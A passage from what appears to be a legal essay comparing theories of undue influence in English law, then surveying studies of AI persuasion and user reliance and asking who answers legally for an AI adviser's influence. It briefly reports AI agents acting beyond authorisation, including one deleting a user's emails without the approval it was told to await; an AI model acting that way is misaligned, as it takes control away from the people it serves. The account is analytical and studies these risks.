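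In *Hewett v First Plus Financial Group Plc* (2010), a wife agreed to a loan that mainly paid off her husband's credit cards, without knowing that he was having an affair. The Court of Appeal held that his abuse of her trust undermined her consent. Michael Briggs, who wrote the judgment, called the abuse an "equitable wrong" and said she did not have to show that her will was completely overborne.

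This fits poorly with Birks and Chin's explanation, because the wife seems to have been quite capable of judging the loan but lacked a fact that her husband should have told her. It is also a little awkward for Briggs, who twelve years later, as Lord Briggs, co-wrote the judgment that found it unnecessary to call undue influence a wrong.

### The standards of a relationship

Mindy Chen-Wishart thinks the debate has hardened into a choice between these two positions, and that neither can succeed alone. As Sheehan describes her view, a person in a relationship of trust lets her guard down because she expects the other person to look after her interests. This affects the quality of her consent and also makes it improper for him to use the relationship to obtain something he should not have. A judge who undoes the transaction holds him to the standards of a relationship in which she was entitled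 to rely on his care.

Someone who buys a used car from a stranger will probably check the tyres, but she may not bother if the seller is her father. If the tyres turn out to be bad, most people would think it shabby of him to say she should have checked. *Undue Influence and Exploitation* explains the doctrine with a similar distinction between the "thick" trust of close relationships and the "thin" trust between people whom the American legal theorist Lon Fuller called "friendly strangers". Most contracts involve thin trust, and undue influence deals with the less common ones made within close relationships. Exploitation still matters on this view, but the relationship determines what counts as exploitation. Bigwood's position is similar, and Sheehan thinks Bigwood and Chen-Wishart are both right to look to the law on fiduciaries, people who must act loyally for someone else.

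The relational account explains why judges are more suspicious of a client's gift to her solicitor than of a wife's gift to her husband, because different standards apply to the two relationships. Dependence cannot explain this, since the wife may well be more dependent than the client.

But some claimants were never entitled to anyone's care. Mr Dowsett, for example, had no reason to expect the Macklins to look after him when his home was at their mercy. Bigwood can easily explain that case as the exploitation of a vulnerable man.

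Miss Allcard's case raises a different problem. By the sisterhood's own standards, a sister ought to give up everything she owned, and Miss Skinner ran the sisterhood as both women thought she should. The Court of Appeal applied an outside standard, that a sister must be free to take advice. Chen-Wishart could reply that the standards proper to anyone with that much influence apply, whatever the members have agreed. This is fair, but it relies a good deal on judges' opinions about how priests and husbands ought to behave.

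### An honest recipient who sought nothing

Bernard, the claimant in *Pesticcio v Huet* (2004), lived in a nursing home and gave his sister Maureen a house he had inherited from their mother. The Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others* records that he had mental and physical disadvantages and well below average understanding. A solicitor had met him several times at Maureen's request. Her barrister insisted she had "done nothing wrong".

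Lord Justice Mummery called this argument a misconception in the passage Neyers complained about, and Maureen lost her appeal. He said that a dishonest or wrongful act is not the court's reason for intervening, and that the court may undo a transaction even if the recipient's conduct "could not be criticised as wrongful".

Birks and Chin can easily explain this, because Bernard was equally dependent on his sister whether she was greedy or kind. But Mummery didn't use their language consistently. He described Bernard's role in the relationship as that of a "victim", and repeated Nourse's requirement of proof that nobody had betrayed or abused the donor's trust.

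Bigwood's side can answer that the rule concerns proof. In Miss Allcard's case, Lord Justice Lindley said that judges undo gifts without evidence of actual influence to protect people "under circumstances which render proof of it impossible". On this reading, an honest recipient sometimes loses because the court can't tell honest recipients from dishonest ones, which is acceptable because the rule also catches people who abuse trust privately. But difficulty of proof can't justify the decision in Miss Allcard's own case, because Lindley was satisfied that nobody had treated her unfairly.

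A better explanation is that the recipient failed to protect the giver. Miss Skinner's rules kept outside advisers away, and Mrs Osborn never told Mr Pritler how much he was giving her. Both women accepted a very large gift from a dependent person without making sure the giver could assess it. Maureen is harder to criticise here because she had at least involved a solicitor. According to *Niersmans v Pesticcio*, a digest of the same judgment, the advice had to be "effective to free the donor" from the influence. A sister who did her best to protect her brother would therefore lose the case if his solicitor advised him badly.

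The law does sometimes hold people responsible without fault. A shopkeeper who sells a defective kettle must usually refund the customer even if he could not have known about the defect. But if Bigwood's theory includes failures without fault, calling the recipient's conduct a "wrong" is mostly another way of saying that the giver did not decide independently.

Chen-Wishart can say that Maureen fell short of a standard her brother was entitled to rely on, without deciding whether she is to blame. For honest recipients, this is very close to Bigwood's idea of a failure to protect, but it does not require calling them wrongdoers.

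### A foolish deal on fair terms

A year before Bernard's case, the Privy Council had come close to saying the opposite in *National Commercial Bank (Jamaica) Ltd v Hew & Ors* (2003). Stephen Hew was an experienced 74-year-old builder who owned a good deal of land near Montego Bay. He was friendly with his bank manager, Mr Cobham, and told him that he had long dreamed of borrowing £1 million. Mr Cobham replied that Mr Hew had to borrow for a purpose. In 1989 Mr Cobham approved an overdraft of 3 million Jamaican dollars, worth about a third of £1 million, for a housing development at Barrett Town. Mr Hew said later that he would have preferred to build elsewhere but "just wanted the money".

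By July 1992 the overdraft had reached 6 million dollars, and Mr Hew had completed two houses, with no roads or electricity. With interest, the debt had grown to more than 137 million dollars by the trial in 2000. The Jamaican courts found undue influence, dismissed the bank's claim and ordered it to return the 18.9 million dollars he had repaid.

The Privy Council reversed them. Lord Millett accepted the finding that Mr Hew trusted Mr Cobham, although he saw little objective evidence for it. But he said that influence, however great, is not enough unless someone has abused it. Equity saves people from being "victimised by other people", not "from the consequences of their own folly". It will leave even a commercially disastrous transaction alone if the terms are fair between the parties. The bank had obtained only what it would have sought from any commercial borrower, and it too wanted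 the development to succeed.

Lord Millett's reasoning favours the exploitation account and relies on the idea of victimisation, which Birks and Chin wanted to remove. He cited Miss Allcard's case in support, which is odd because the judges in that case found nobody who had victimised her.

The result supports Bigwood's explanation less than the reasoning does. The Privy Council found that the development was Mr Hew's own idea, and he said he would have built wherever the manager told him to. Birks and Chin could say that he was reckless rather than dependent. Chen-Wishart could say that a customer isn't entitled to rely on his bank to judge his building projects, at least when he never asked it to.

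It also matters that Bernard made a gift and Mr Hew took a loan. A gift always enriches the recipient at the giver's expense, so a judge does not have to look for an unfair advantage, and an honest recipient who returns it is usually no worse off than before. The bank, however, had paid out money to Mr Hew. Lord Millett pointed out that if a court set such a loan aside, the borrower would have to repay what he had drawn, with interest at a rate fixed by the court. Mr Hew could therefore have gained little more than a lower interest rate. The Jamaican order had instead left him with a half-finished development that had cost him nothing.

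This reconciles the results of the two cases fairly well, but their language still conflicts. Lord Millett required the influencer to have "unfairly exploited" his influence, which is hard to say of someone whose conduct nobody can criticise.

### A gift to a third person

Suppose an accountant runs an elderly client's affairs and persuades him to give £80,000 to a hospice that the accountant admires. The accountant gains nothing, and the hospice does not know about the persuasion.

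Mitchell (2003), writing two days after the decision in *National Commercial Bank (Jamaica) Ltd v Hew*, noticed that Lord Millett's test there seems to exclude a case like this. That test requires the influencer to have obtained an unfair advantage from the vulnerable person, and the accountant has obtained none. Under Lord Nicholls's test in the House of Lords, it is enough that ordinary motives do not explain the transaction, so the client could still rely on the presumption. Lord Nicholls was one of the five judges in *Hew*, so they probably did not mean to narrow his test. They were dealing with a bank that had lent its own money, and were probably not thinking about gifts to a third party such as a hospice.

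Bigwood's defenders could widen the idea of advantage to include getting one's way. The accountant used a trusting man's money for a cause of his own, which could reasonably be called exploitation. Lord Justice Bowen said in Miss Allcard's case that someone with dominant religious influence may not benefit "directly or indirectly". But an accountant who sincerely thought the client would want the gift, and had no special interest in the hospice, seems to gain no advantage even in this wider sense.

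Birks and Chin don't have this difficulty, because the client's judgment is equally impaired whoever gets the money. Chen-Wishart can say that the accountant neglected his client's interests, and it makes no difference to the client that someone else benefited.

Neither point explains why the hospice, which never influenced anyone, should have to return the money. The obvious explanation is that the hospice gave nothing in exchange, which would also count against it under the American contract rule.

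### A wise decision made in total dependence

Suppose a widow leaves every decision to her brother. Her flat needs repairs that she can't afford. He tells her to sell it to him at a full independent valuation, and she signs without thinking about it. The sale is sensible, and she would very probably have made it if she had thought about it. Two years later, prices have risen sharply and she wants the flat back.

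On Birks and Chin's account, she has a good claim. She exercised no independent judgment, and the fair price doesn't change that. Judges would not presume undue influence from such an ordinary sale, but she could try to prove her dependence directly. She would have to return the price, and long delay might defeat her claim. Even so, she could seek to undo the sale if property prices rose and leave it alone if they fell. Respect for her autonomy does not obviously require giving her that option.

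Under Lord Millett's test the sale would stand, because it was fair between the two of them. Bigwood's test seems less strict, since Sheehan cites him for the view that courts should be able to undo even a fair transaction if it resulted from undue influence. That view fits the decision about Mrs Pitt. Bigwood would ask whether the brother took proper care of the seller's interests as well as paying a proper price.

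On the relational account, which gives the most natural answer, the brother has a strong case for keeping the flat because the widow relied on him to look after her interests and he did. But he was also the buyer, and a judge might think she was entitled to advice from someone who wasn't. Sheehan describes a related rule for fiduciaries who deal with the people they serve. If the weaker party had no competent independent advice, the fiduciary must have disclosed everything relevant and the deal must be fair. A brother who met both conditions would have done about as much as most people expect.

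Birks and Chin better explain gifts to honest recipients, while Bigwood's account is stronger for contracts in which both sides have given something. Chen-Wishart's account can cover most cases of both kinds, but it is the vaguest of the three because so much depends on what each relationship requires. The table sets out what a claimant would have to show under each account.

| Account | Impaired judgment | Wrongdoing | Benefit to the influencer | Bad bargain |
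|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired consent (Birks and Chin) | Required, to a marked degree | Not required | Not required | Not required, but may be evidence of dependence |
| Exploitation (Bigwood) | Not enough alone | Required, but failure to protect may count | Usual; *Hew* requires an unfair advantage | Not required, but *Hew* protects a fair deal |
| Relational (Chen-Wishart) | A lowered guard is enough | Breach of the relationship's standards, which need not be dishonest | Usual, but a benefit to someone else may count | Not required, but relevant to whether he looked after her |

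## How much AI advisers influence people, as measured so far

All three accounts start with someone who already has influence over another person. A solicitor or a Mother Superior can clearly have such influence. Whether an AI system can is partly a factual question, and researchers have begun to measure how much these systems influence people.

Studies of AI advice have measured several things that are easy to confuse. Suppose a woman asks an AI system whether to sell her house. It may persuade her that selling is a good idea. She may follow its advice and sell, which is a separate effect, since she could be persuaded and still not sell, or sell while still having doubts. Or she may sell because the system recommended it, without ever considering whether its reasons were good.

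Following advice without scrutiny comes closest to a relationship of influence, in which the weaker person may agree to whatever the other proposes. A woman who changes her mind after hearing a good argument isn't in that position, and neither is a driver who follows a stranger's advice to turn back because the road ahead is flooded.

### Changing people's minds

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation with a partner who argued for it. The conversation typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI system. As a baseline,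 other participants had an ordinary, non-political chat with ChatGPT.

The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. There were also 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy proposals, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI persuaders were six models from four companies, instructed to persuade by providing information.

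| Persuader | Average shift in agreement beyond the baseline (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

After the debaters had lost, 43 of them had two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

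Limiting the AI to human message length and speed made much more difference, eliminating its lead over the coached debaters. It normally sent messages of about 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. The limits also reduced the number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds.

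The AI's advantage seems to have come largely from saying more. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why this works. Each extra claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that a particular reader finds convincing. The third possibility, and the only one that looks like a failure of scrutiny, is that people treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without thinking much about what is on it.

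False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of the partner's information was false. A participant might have weighed the arguments carefully without knowing which claims were true.

Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the proposals again. Among these participants, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This decline is less reassuring for contracts than for elections, because a person who signs a contract while convinced is still bound by it after she changes her mind back.

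### Getting people to give money

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of survey answers. Each of 2,888 participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic. Others talked to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with an ordinary chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7p, and talking to Claude raised it by about 21p. After talking to Claude, more people donated, and donors gave larger amounts. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they could not detect an effect from either kind of conversation.

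This experiment measured whether people did what the persuader asked, and the AI was about three times as effective as people who do this task for a living. But the money at stake was a £1 windfall. Under Lord Justice Lindley's test, ordinary charity easily explains a gift of that size, and the result doesn't show that Claude could talk someone into giving away her savings.

In all four experiments, the persuader was also a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages from friends can be unusually effective, so the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders people already know and trust. This seriously limits what the experiments show about undue influence, because the doctrine is mostly about people the giver already trusts. The son who brings his mother a transfer form doesn't need a long list of factual claims to persuade her, because she has trusted him with her money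 for ten years. Most of what the AI systems did would count as lawful persuasion under the rule for wills, since they got people to agree rather than to give in.

### Handing decisions to an assistant

Evidence about trust has to come from people who use AI systems in their own lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they wrote the paper. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had another AI model rate each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. More than 95% of its ratings came within one level of a human rater's, although this is a fairly generous test on a four-level scale.

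They looked for three ways in which a conversation might leave someone less able to run her own life:

- **Reality distortion:** she comes to believe something false, for example because Claude confirms her suspicion that her colleagues are spying on her.
- **Value judgment distortion:** she lets Claude decide what is right or what matters, for example by asking whether her partner is "toxic" and accepting the verdict.
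- **Action distortion:** she hands over a personal decision or action, for example by sending her boyfriend a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it.

In its summary of the research, Anthropic estimates that severe reality distortion occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, severe value judgment distortion in about 1 in 2,100, and severe action distortion in about 1 in 6,000. Mild cases of each kind occurred in roughly 1 in 50 to 70 conversations.

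Sharma and colleagues also recorded several conditions that might make harm more likely, two of which resemble conditions judges describe in undue influence cases. In about 1 in 2,500 conversations, the user seemed so dependent on Claude that they could not get through the day without it. In about 1 in 3,900, the user treated Claude as an authority to submit to, and some of these users called it "Master".

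These rates are low, but they are per conversation, and a large share of the conversations were about things like software. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions. The researchers also couldn't link one conversation to the next, so the figures would miss a man who asks Claude one sensible question about his finances every morning and always does what it recommends. He may depend on Claude more than someone who calls it "Master" once.

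### Do users push back?

In the moderate and severe cases, users typically asked for direction, with questions such as "what should I do?", and Anthropic reports that they usually accepted Claude's answers "with minimal pushback". Users rarely resisted when they wanted a moral verdict. They resisted somewhat more often when Claude was telling them what to do or writing their messages, but they still usually accepted its response.

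This is limited evidence that people follow AI advice without scrutiny, because the result is partly built into the method. The rating model counted a conversation as a severe case of action distortion because the user was handing over many decisions, and such a user would probably accept the answers. Her behaviour doesn't show how often ordinary users resist. Transcripts are also a poor guide to what users think or do outside the conversation. A user may think hard about a draft before replying "perfect", or raise no objection and then ignore the advice.

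For reasons like this, Sharma and colleagues say that they mainly measured the potential for harm. They compare Claude to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what she understands about her own health. He could easily lead her into treatment she would not want, but judging whether he has done so requires knowing what she values, and a person's values seldom appear in a transcript. English law similarly presumes that a doctor has influence over a patient, but treats abuse of that influence as a separate question. Severe "potential" is therefore some evidence of a relationship of influence, but not of its abuse.

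The researchers did find some signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% a user appeared to have taken an action that did not reflect their values. Some people sent a relative or former partner a message that Claude drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because most people who regret following advice don't return to tell the adviser. But regret is weak evidence, since people also regret messages they wrote themselves.

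Users' ratings are not much help in spotting the problem. People gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. They were less positive than average when they seemed to regret what they had done, but those who had adopted false beliefs remained pleased, much as Mrs Lakatosh thought very highly of Roger Jacobs. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was due to a change in Claude, in its users, or in the kind of user who leaves ratings.

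A controlled trial can measure more directly whether people act on advice. Sharma and colleagues cite one by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who found that people readily follow personal advice from AI but that following it does not improve their well-being. People who readily follow advice may still have thought about it first.

### Conclusions and reasons

If people scrutinise advice, they should care about the reasons behind it as well as the conclusion. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues tested something close to this in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), with 121 people in the United States and Britain. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers.

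One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a presentation for work. If a participant's answers showed that she cared more about other people than about achievement, one adviser told her to go because being there would show that she cared. A second also told her to go, but because it would strengthen her reputation. The third appealed to her friendship but told her to stay home, since she would be a better friend in the long run if she didn't overextend herself.

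The researchers asked participants which adviser they would want to consult about a similar decision of their own. In 40% of cases, participants chose the adviser who shared their values but recommended the other option. In 31%, they chose the one who matched them on both counts, and in 29%, the one who reached their conclusion for the wrong reasons.

Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advisers to show them alternatives, as long as the reasons are ones they care about. Another possible explanation is that the researchers misjudged which option some participants favoured, because they inferred it from a questionnaire and did not ask participants what they would actually do. A woman who scored slightly higher on kindness than on achievement might still think she ought to prepare for work, in which case the adviser classed as disagreeing with her would actually have agreed.

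The participants then considered new tasks for which they could refuse help. They turned down all three advisers 12% of the time when they would only be consulting one, 27% when the adviser would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. So people who were willing to hear an AI system's opinion were often unwilling to let it decide. Participants also no longer preferred the adviser who shared their reasons but not their conclusion. Those whose questionnaires showed clearer priorities were more likely to refuse consultation and drafting, but the researchers found no reliable link when the adviser would act for them.

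This is mildly encouraging for anyone worried about blind trust. But the tasks were hypothetical, participants never had to follow any advice, and they had just spent time comparing advisers, which probably made them more thoughtful than usual. The results suggest that people care about reasons when choosing an adviser, but not that they keep checking those reasons once they rely on the adviser.

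### Two advisers who disagree

A person who can't assess one adviser's reasons might do better if she hears another adviser argue against them. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors this way. Two systems would argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose.

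Early experiments gave mixed results on whether hearing opposing arguments helps people choose the right answer. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022), people answered questions about a long text they had not read in full, with one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not make them more accurate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), the two sides could reply to each other. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

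People wrote the arguments in both of those experiments, but *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used AI debaters. Human judges who read the debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who read no debate.

The gain from 74% to 84% suggests that an opposing adviser can improve someone's judgment as well as confuse her. But these questions had correct answers in a text, and the debaters in the two successful experiments could support their claims with quotations that the judge knew were genuine. The woman deciding whether to sell her house has nothing like that to settle the argument. If both advisers make dozens of claims about the housing market, and she can't tell true claims from false ones any better than the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could, she may side with whichever adviser writes more.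 An opposing adviser seems most useful when he can point to something she can check herself.

Participants in Park and colleagues' study read conflicting advice from three advisers side by side, and they were quite willing to choose an adviser who recommended the option their values did not favour. The researchers recorded which adviser participants liked, but not whether reading all three led anyone to a better decision.

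### From these systems to a superintelligence

Champion debaters were more persuasive than members of the public, and current AI systems were more persuasive still, but the experiments don't support extending that trend to a superintelligence that can persuade anyone of anything. The AI's advantage came with the amount it wrote, and at human length and speed it did about as well as the coached debaters. A person can only read so much in a quarter of an hour, so a system that wrote ten times as much might gain very little. However, the experiments tested only current models, and a superintelligence might be able to work out the one argument that would move a particular reader and make it in 50 words.

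The studies also cover short periods, while the trust that matters in undue influence often takes years to develop. Oberman (2026) argues formally in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* that a person's reliance on an adviser can deepen through use even when each answer looks harmless. If he is right, a researcher who examines conversations one at a time could approve all of them and miss the user's growing reliance. She would have to follow the same people for months to see it.

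Following advice without scrutiny may also mean something different when the adviser is a superintelligence. Careful users can often find the mistakes current AI systems make, so a user who never checks is usually being a bit careless. With a superintelligence, even a user's most careful checking might not show whether the advice is good, but following it might still be sensible if the system's record was good enough. The careless user and the sensible one could look the same in a transcript, since both ask what to do and then thank the AI for its answer.

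An experiment could begin to separate them by varying the adviser's reliability and seeing whether people check less as it improves. But the researchers would need to know when the advice was wrong. They can know this about a reading-comprehension question, or a claim about British policy that someone can look up. If a superintelligence recommended selling the house for reasons that no human expert could assess, the researchers could judge the advice little better than the woman who owned it.

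## Who would answer in law for an AI adviser's influence

The woman who sold her house on a superintelligence's advice still needs someone to sue, even if she can prove that she trusted the system completely and sold because it told her to. A claim of undue influence is mainly a claim to get property back, so it is usually brought against whoever received the property. Miss Skinner had both influenced Miss Allcard and kept the railway stock, so she was the obvious defendant. An AI adviser owns nothing, and the buyer of the house may never have heard of it.

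There is no known decided case in which someone pleaded undue influence by an AI system. Browning (2026), a retired Texas appeal judge, reports that wrongful-death suits are pending in several American states after teenagers killed themselves, allegedly at the urging of companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner. These claims differ from undue influence because a judge can decide them without considering whether a gift or contract should stand.

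In *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, the Australian law professors Paterson and Bant (2026) explore whether and how the doctrine could apply to AI systems. AI assistants offer expertise and use data about the user to tailor their advice, which is useful but may also give them influence over her choices. Paterson and Bant raise the difficulty that courts have generally applied the doctrine to influence between humans, whereas an AI system is not sentient and pursues purposes that humans have defined.

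How much it matters who answers for an AI adviser's influence depends on why courts set these choices aside. If they do so because the claimant's judgment was impaired, it should matter little whether she depended on a priest or a machine. If they do so because someone exploited her or failed to protect her, a court has to find a person or company responsible for what the system did.

A court can often find who is responsible by looking for the humans who defined the system's purposes, for example when a company has told its assistant to promote its own insurance. But AI systems also do things that nobody asked for. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes a security researcher at Meta who told her AI agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but the agent deleted them without it. The paper also cites a UK AI Security Institute report in which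 agents took unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases. If an assistant started urging users to sign quickly and nobody had intended it, a court that insisted on a human purpose might find nobody responsible.

### The deployer

The easiest case is when the deployer, the company that offers the system to users, is also the buyer of the house. Companies always influence people through someone or something else. In *Lloyds Bank v Bundy*, the farmer relied on the bank's manager, and the bank lost its security over his farmhouse. It would be strange if the bank could have kept that security by replacing the manager with an AI system that gave the same advice.

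Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, give a general argument for this. They say that using an AI agent in place of a human one should not reduce a person's duty of care. Since AI programs lack human intentions, a court can either presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or judge the people who design and use it by an objective standard, such as reasonable care. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also treat "machine intent" in contract law as a fiction.

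Ayres and Balkin explain why liability sometimes depends on what a human defendant was thinking. A newspaper that feared liability for every honest mistake would withhold much that was true and useful. An AI program has no liberty to protect and will not withhold information for fear of a lawsuit, so this reason for leniency doesn't apply to it.

Their worked examples concern defamation and copyright, but the first approach is easy to apply to actual undue influence. Suppose an assistant tells a lonely woman every evening that her family is after her money and that she must sell before they find out. A judge could treat the assistant as intending to isolate and hurry her, without deciding whether it has a mind.

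Reasonable care is a worse fit for presumed undue influence. A deployer might test its system thoroughly, warn users not to rely on it, and still buy a house from someone who does whatever the system suggests. The deployer has probably taken reasonable care, but so has a nephew who sends his aunt to an excellent solicitor before she makes him a gift, and he may still lose the gift. A negligence rule alone would therefore protect the seller against a company less well than the present law protects the aunt against her nephew.

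A negligence claim also normally requires a loss, and the woman may have sold at a fair price. Smakman (2025), in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms*, describes how the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the law firm AWO analysed four realistic scenarios, including one in which an assistant managed a user's purchases and investments against her financial interests. In all four, they struggled to find an effective legal route to redress. Smakman notes that the standard of care for these systems is poorly defined, and that users who rely on them too much may weaken their own cases by missing chances to limit the damage. The woman's trust in the system could therefore count against her in negligence, whereas in an undue influence claim, heavy reliance is part of what the claimant tries to prove.

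Ayres and Balkin propose a stricter standard for some systems. A company that uses AI to perform a fiduciary's functions would owe its clients the highest care. But they don't explain how to tell when a system is performing those functions.

### When a deployer owes loyalty

This omission is Marks's main objection to their account. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026), Marks argues that a deployer can become a fiduciary because of how its system behaves towards a user. A court would look at how the company designed and markets the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users rely on it. What the system says could therefore help create a duty that the deployer owes. If an assistant tells a user that it is her financial adviser and will always put her first, the company can't easily say that it only supplied software.

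The deployer would then owe three familiar duties:

- **Loyalty:** it may not deal for its own benefit at the user's expense, take kickbacks, or exploit her emotional reliance.
- **Care:** the system must be as competent as its purpose and actual abilities require.
- **Confidentiality:** the deployer may not sell or disclose what the user has told the system without authority.

These duties would cover only what the system had undertaken to do for that user. A company with a medical chatbot would not owe everything that a doctor owes a patient. Marks also thinks companies should not be able to escape the duties through standard terms of service.

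Loyalty matters most when the deployer is not the buyer. Suppose a property company secretly pays the deployer a fee for each seller it sends. Undoing the sale would get the house back, but the deployer might keep its fee. Courts can sometimes order money instead of property. In *Mahoney v Purnell* (1996), the judge awarded compensation to a man who had sold shares in a family hotel company that later went into liquidation. But that order was against the person who had benefited from the sale. Under fiduciary law, the woman could claim the deployer's secret fee even if she had lost nothing on the sale.

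Marks believes courts can begin to recognise these duties without new legislation. Genasci Smith and colleagues also want deployers and developers to owe loyalty, but they doubt that the common law will impose it. An agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent directly, and a user does not control the company behind her assistant. They therefore want Congress to create the duty by statute for agents acting with a user's delegated authority, starting in regulated fields such as healthcare and finance.

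This objection is weaker than it looks, because agency is only one kind of fiduciary relationship. Trustees owe loyalty to beneficiaries who usually can't tell them what to do, and Marks relies on the broader method judges use to recognise new fiduciaries from the facts. Genasci Smith and colleagues have a stronger argument about enforcement. If a travel agent's AI books a more expensive hotel because the hotel is an affiliate, the customer probably never sees the cheaper one, and would gain little by suing if she did. The loss on a house might justify a lawsuit, but the seller would still have to discover the fee.

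Users who rely on a system more than its deployer encouraged pose another difficulty. Marks recognises that some people project authority onto a system that was never presented as having it, and thinks the duties should vary accordingly. Some of the users in Sharma and colleagues' research called Claude "Master", though Anthropic does not advertise it that way. Undue influence may suit such cases better than fiduciary law because it can arise from actual dependence, whatever the company promised. But the claim would still be most useful against someone who had received property from the user.

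*AI Agents are not ready* raises a further problem, which is that no single company controls a system's behaviour. One firm may train the model, another may host it, and others may build the product or supply its tools, while users shape it with their own instructions. This makes it hard to say who owes loyalty. Ayres and Balkin would give each company a duty that depends on its role. A claim to undo a transaction is simpler, because the woman can identify who has her house without working out each company's share of the influence. She must still show a connection between that person and the influence.

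### A buyer or recipient who did not run the system

An outsider who bought the house can keep it unless he had notice of the influence or the influencer was his agent. A charity that received it as a gift on an assistant's recommendation would generally have to return it, even if the charity knew nothing of the influence.

It is unclear what should alert a buyer that an AI system has influenced the seller. He may know that she consulted one, but plenty of people do that and still decide for themselves. He learns more if he sees her ask it about every term and accept each answer without reading it. Even then, he may reasonably think she is being sensible, particularly if the advice is better than any solicitor could give her.

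A buyer who pays the deployer to recommend him is less innocent, since he has paid to influence people who may think the advice is neutral. Genasci Smith and colleagues illustrate the conflict of interest with Amazon's shopping agent, which recommends products based on a customer's shopping history and preferences, and could steer her towards Amazon's advertising partners. They do not show that it does so, but point out that customers cannot tell how far its recommendations serve Amazon's interests rather than their own.

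A court could treat the deployer as the paying buyer's agent, which would make the buyer answerable for the assistant's influence. The buyer might reply that he bought advertising, which is lawful. A flat fee to appear in a list of buyers seems harmless, but a fee for every seller the assistant persuades is much closer to hiring a salesman whom the seller mistakes for her own adviser. Judges already have rules on notice and agency, but no decision applies them to this kind of payment.

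### A user who steers someone else

The law is easier to apply when a person uses an AI system to influence someone else. Suppose the son who manages his mother's money also sets up her AI assistant and secretly instructs it to encourage her to give him her flat. He is influencing her through the assistant, much as he might through a friend he had paid to praise him. Ayres and Balkin make a similar distinction in defamation. Someone who writes a prompt has human intentions, even though the program does not, so the ordinary rules should apply to that person.

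The son's instruction would be excellent evidence. Judges often have to infer what happened in private, as they did with Anna and Rita Rea, but here there might be a written record of what he wanted the assistant to do. But the mother may have trouble obtaining it. Smakman says that British data protection law entitles users to general information about how a company processes their data, but not to an account of how an assistant operated in a particular case. A court could order the son or the deployer to produce the record during a lawsuit, though the mother would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

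She might also trust the assistant while distrusting her son. To use the presumption, she would have to show that his control of her adviser gave him influence over her. Extending the presumption this way seems reasonable, because someone who secretly controls the adviser she relies on can sway her decisions whether or not she trusts him. Lord Nicholls declined to list the relevant relationships, which leaves room for this extension.

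If she left him the flat in her will, her other children would have to meet the stricter test of coercion, which gentle persuasion by an assistant would not satisfy. They could use a separate ground, fraudulent calumny, if the son had turned her against them with accusations, knowing they were false or not caring whether they were true. But if the assistant, without any instruction, wrongly told her that her daughter was stealing from her, nobody would have the dishonest state of mind that this ground requires. A judge could fill the gap by ascribing to the program an intention to cause foreseeable consequences, as Ayres and Balkin suggest, but would also have to ascribe dishonesty to it.

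### The AI system itself

The woman cannot sue the AI system, because it is not a legal person. It can't own her house or pay a judgment, and Genasci Smith and colleagues give this as a reason for placing the duty of loyalty on developers and deployers. Brown (2025) similarly argues in *AI and trusteeship* that a trustee's duties rule out an AI system for the role. If she sent money to an account that her assistant operated, she would claim against the person or company that owned the account.

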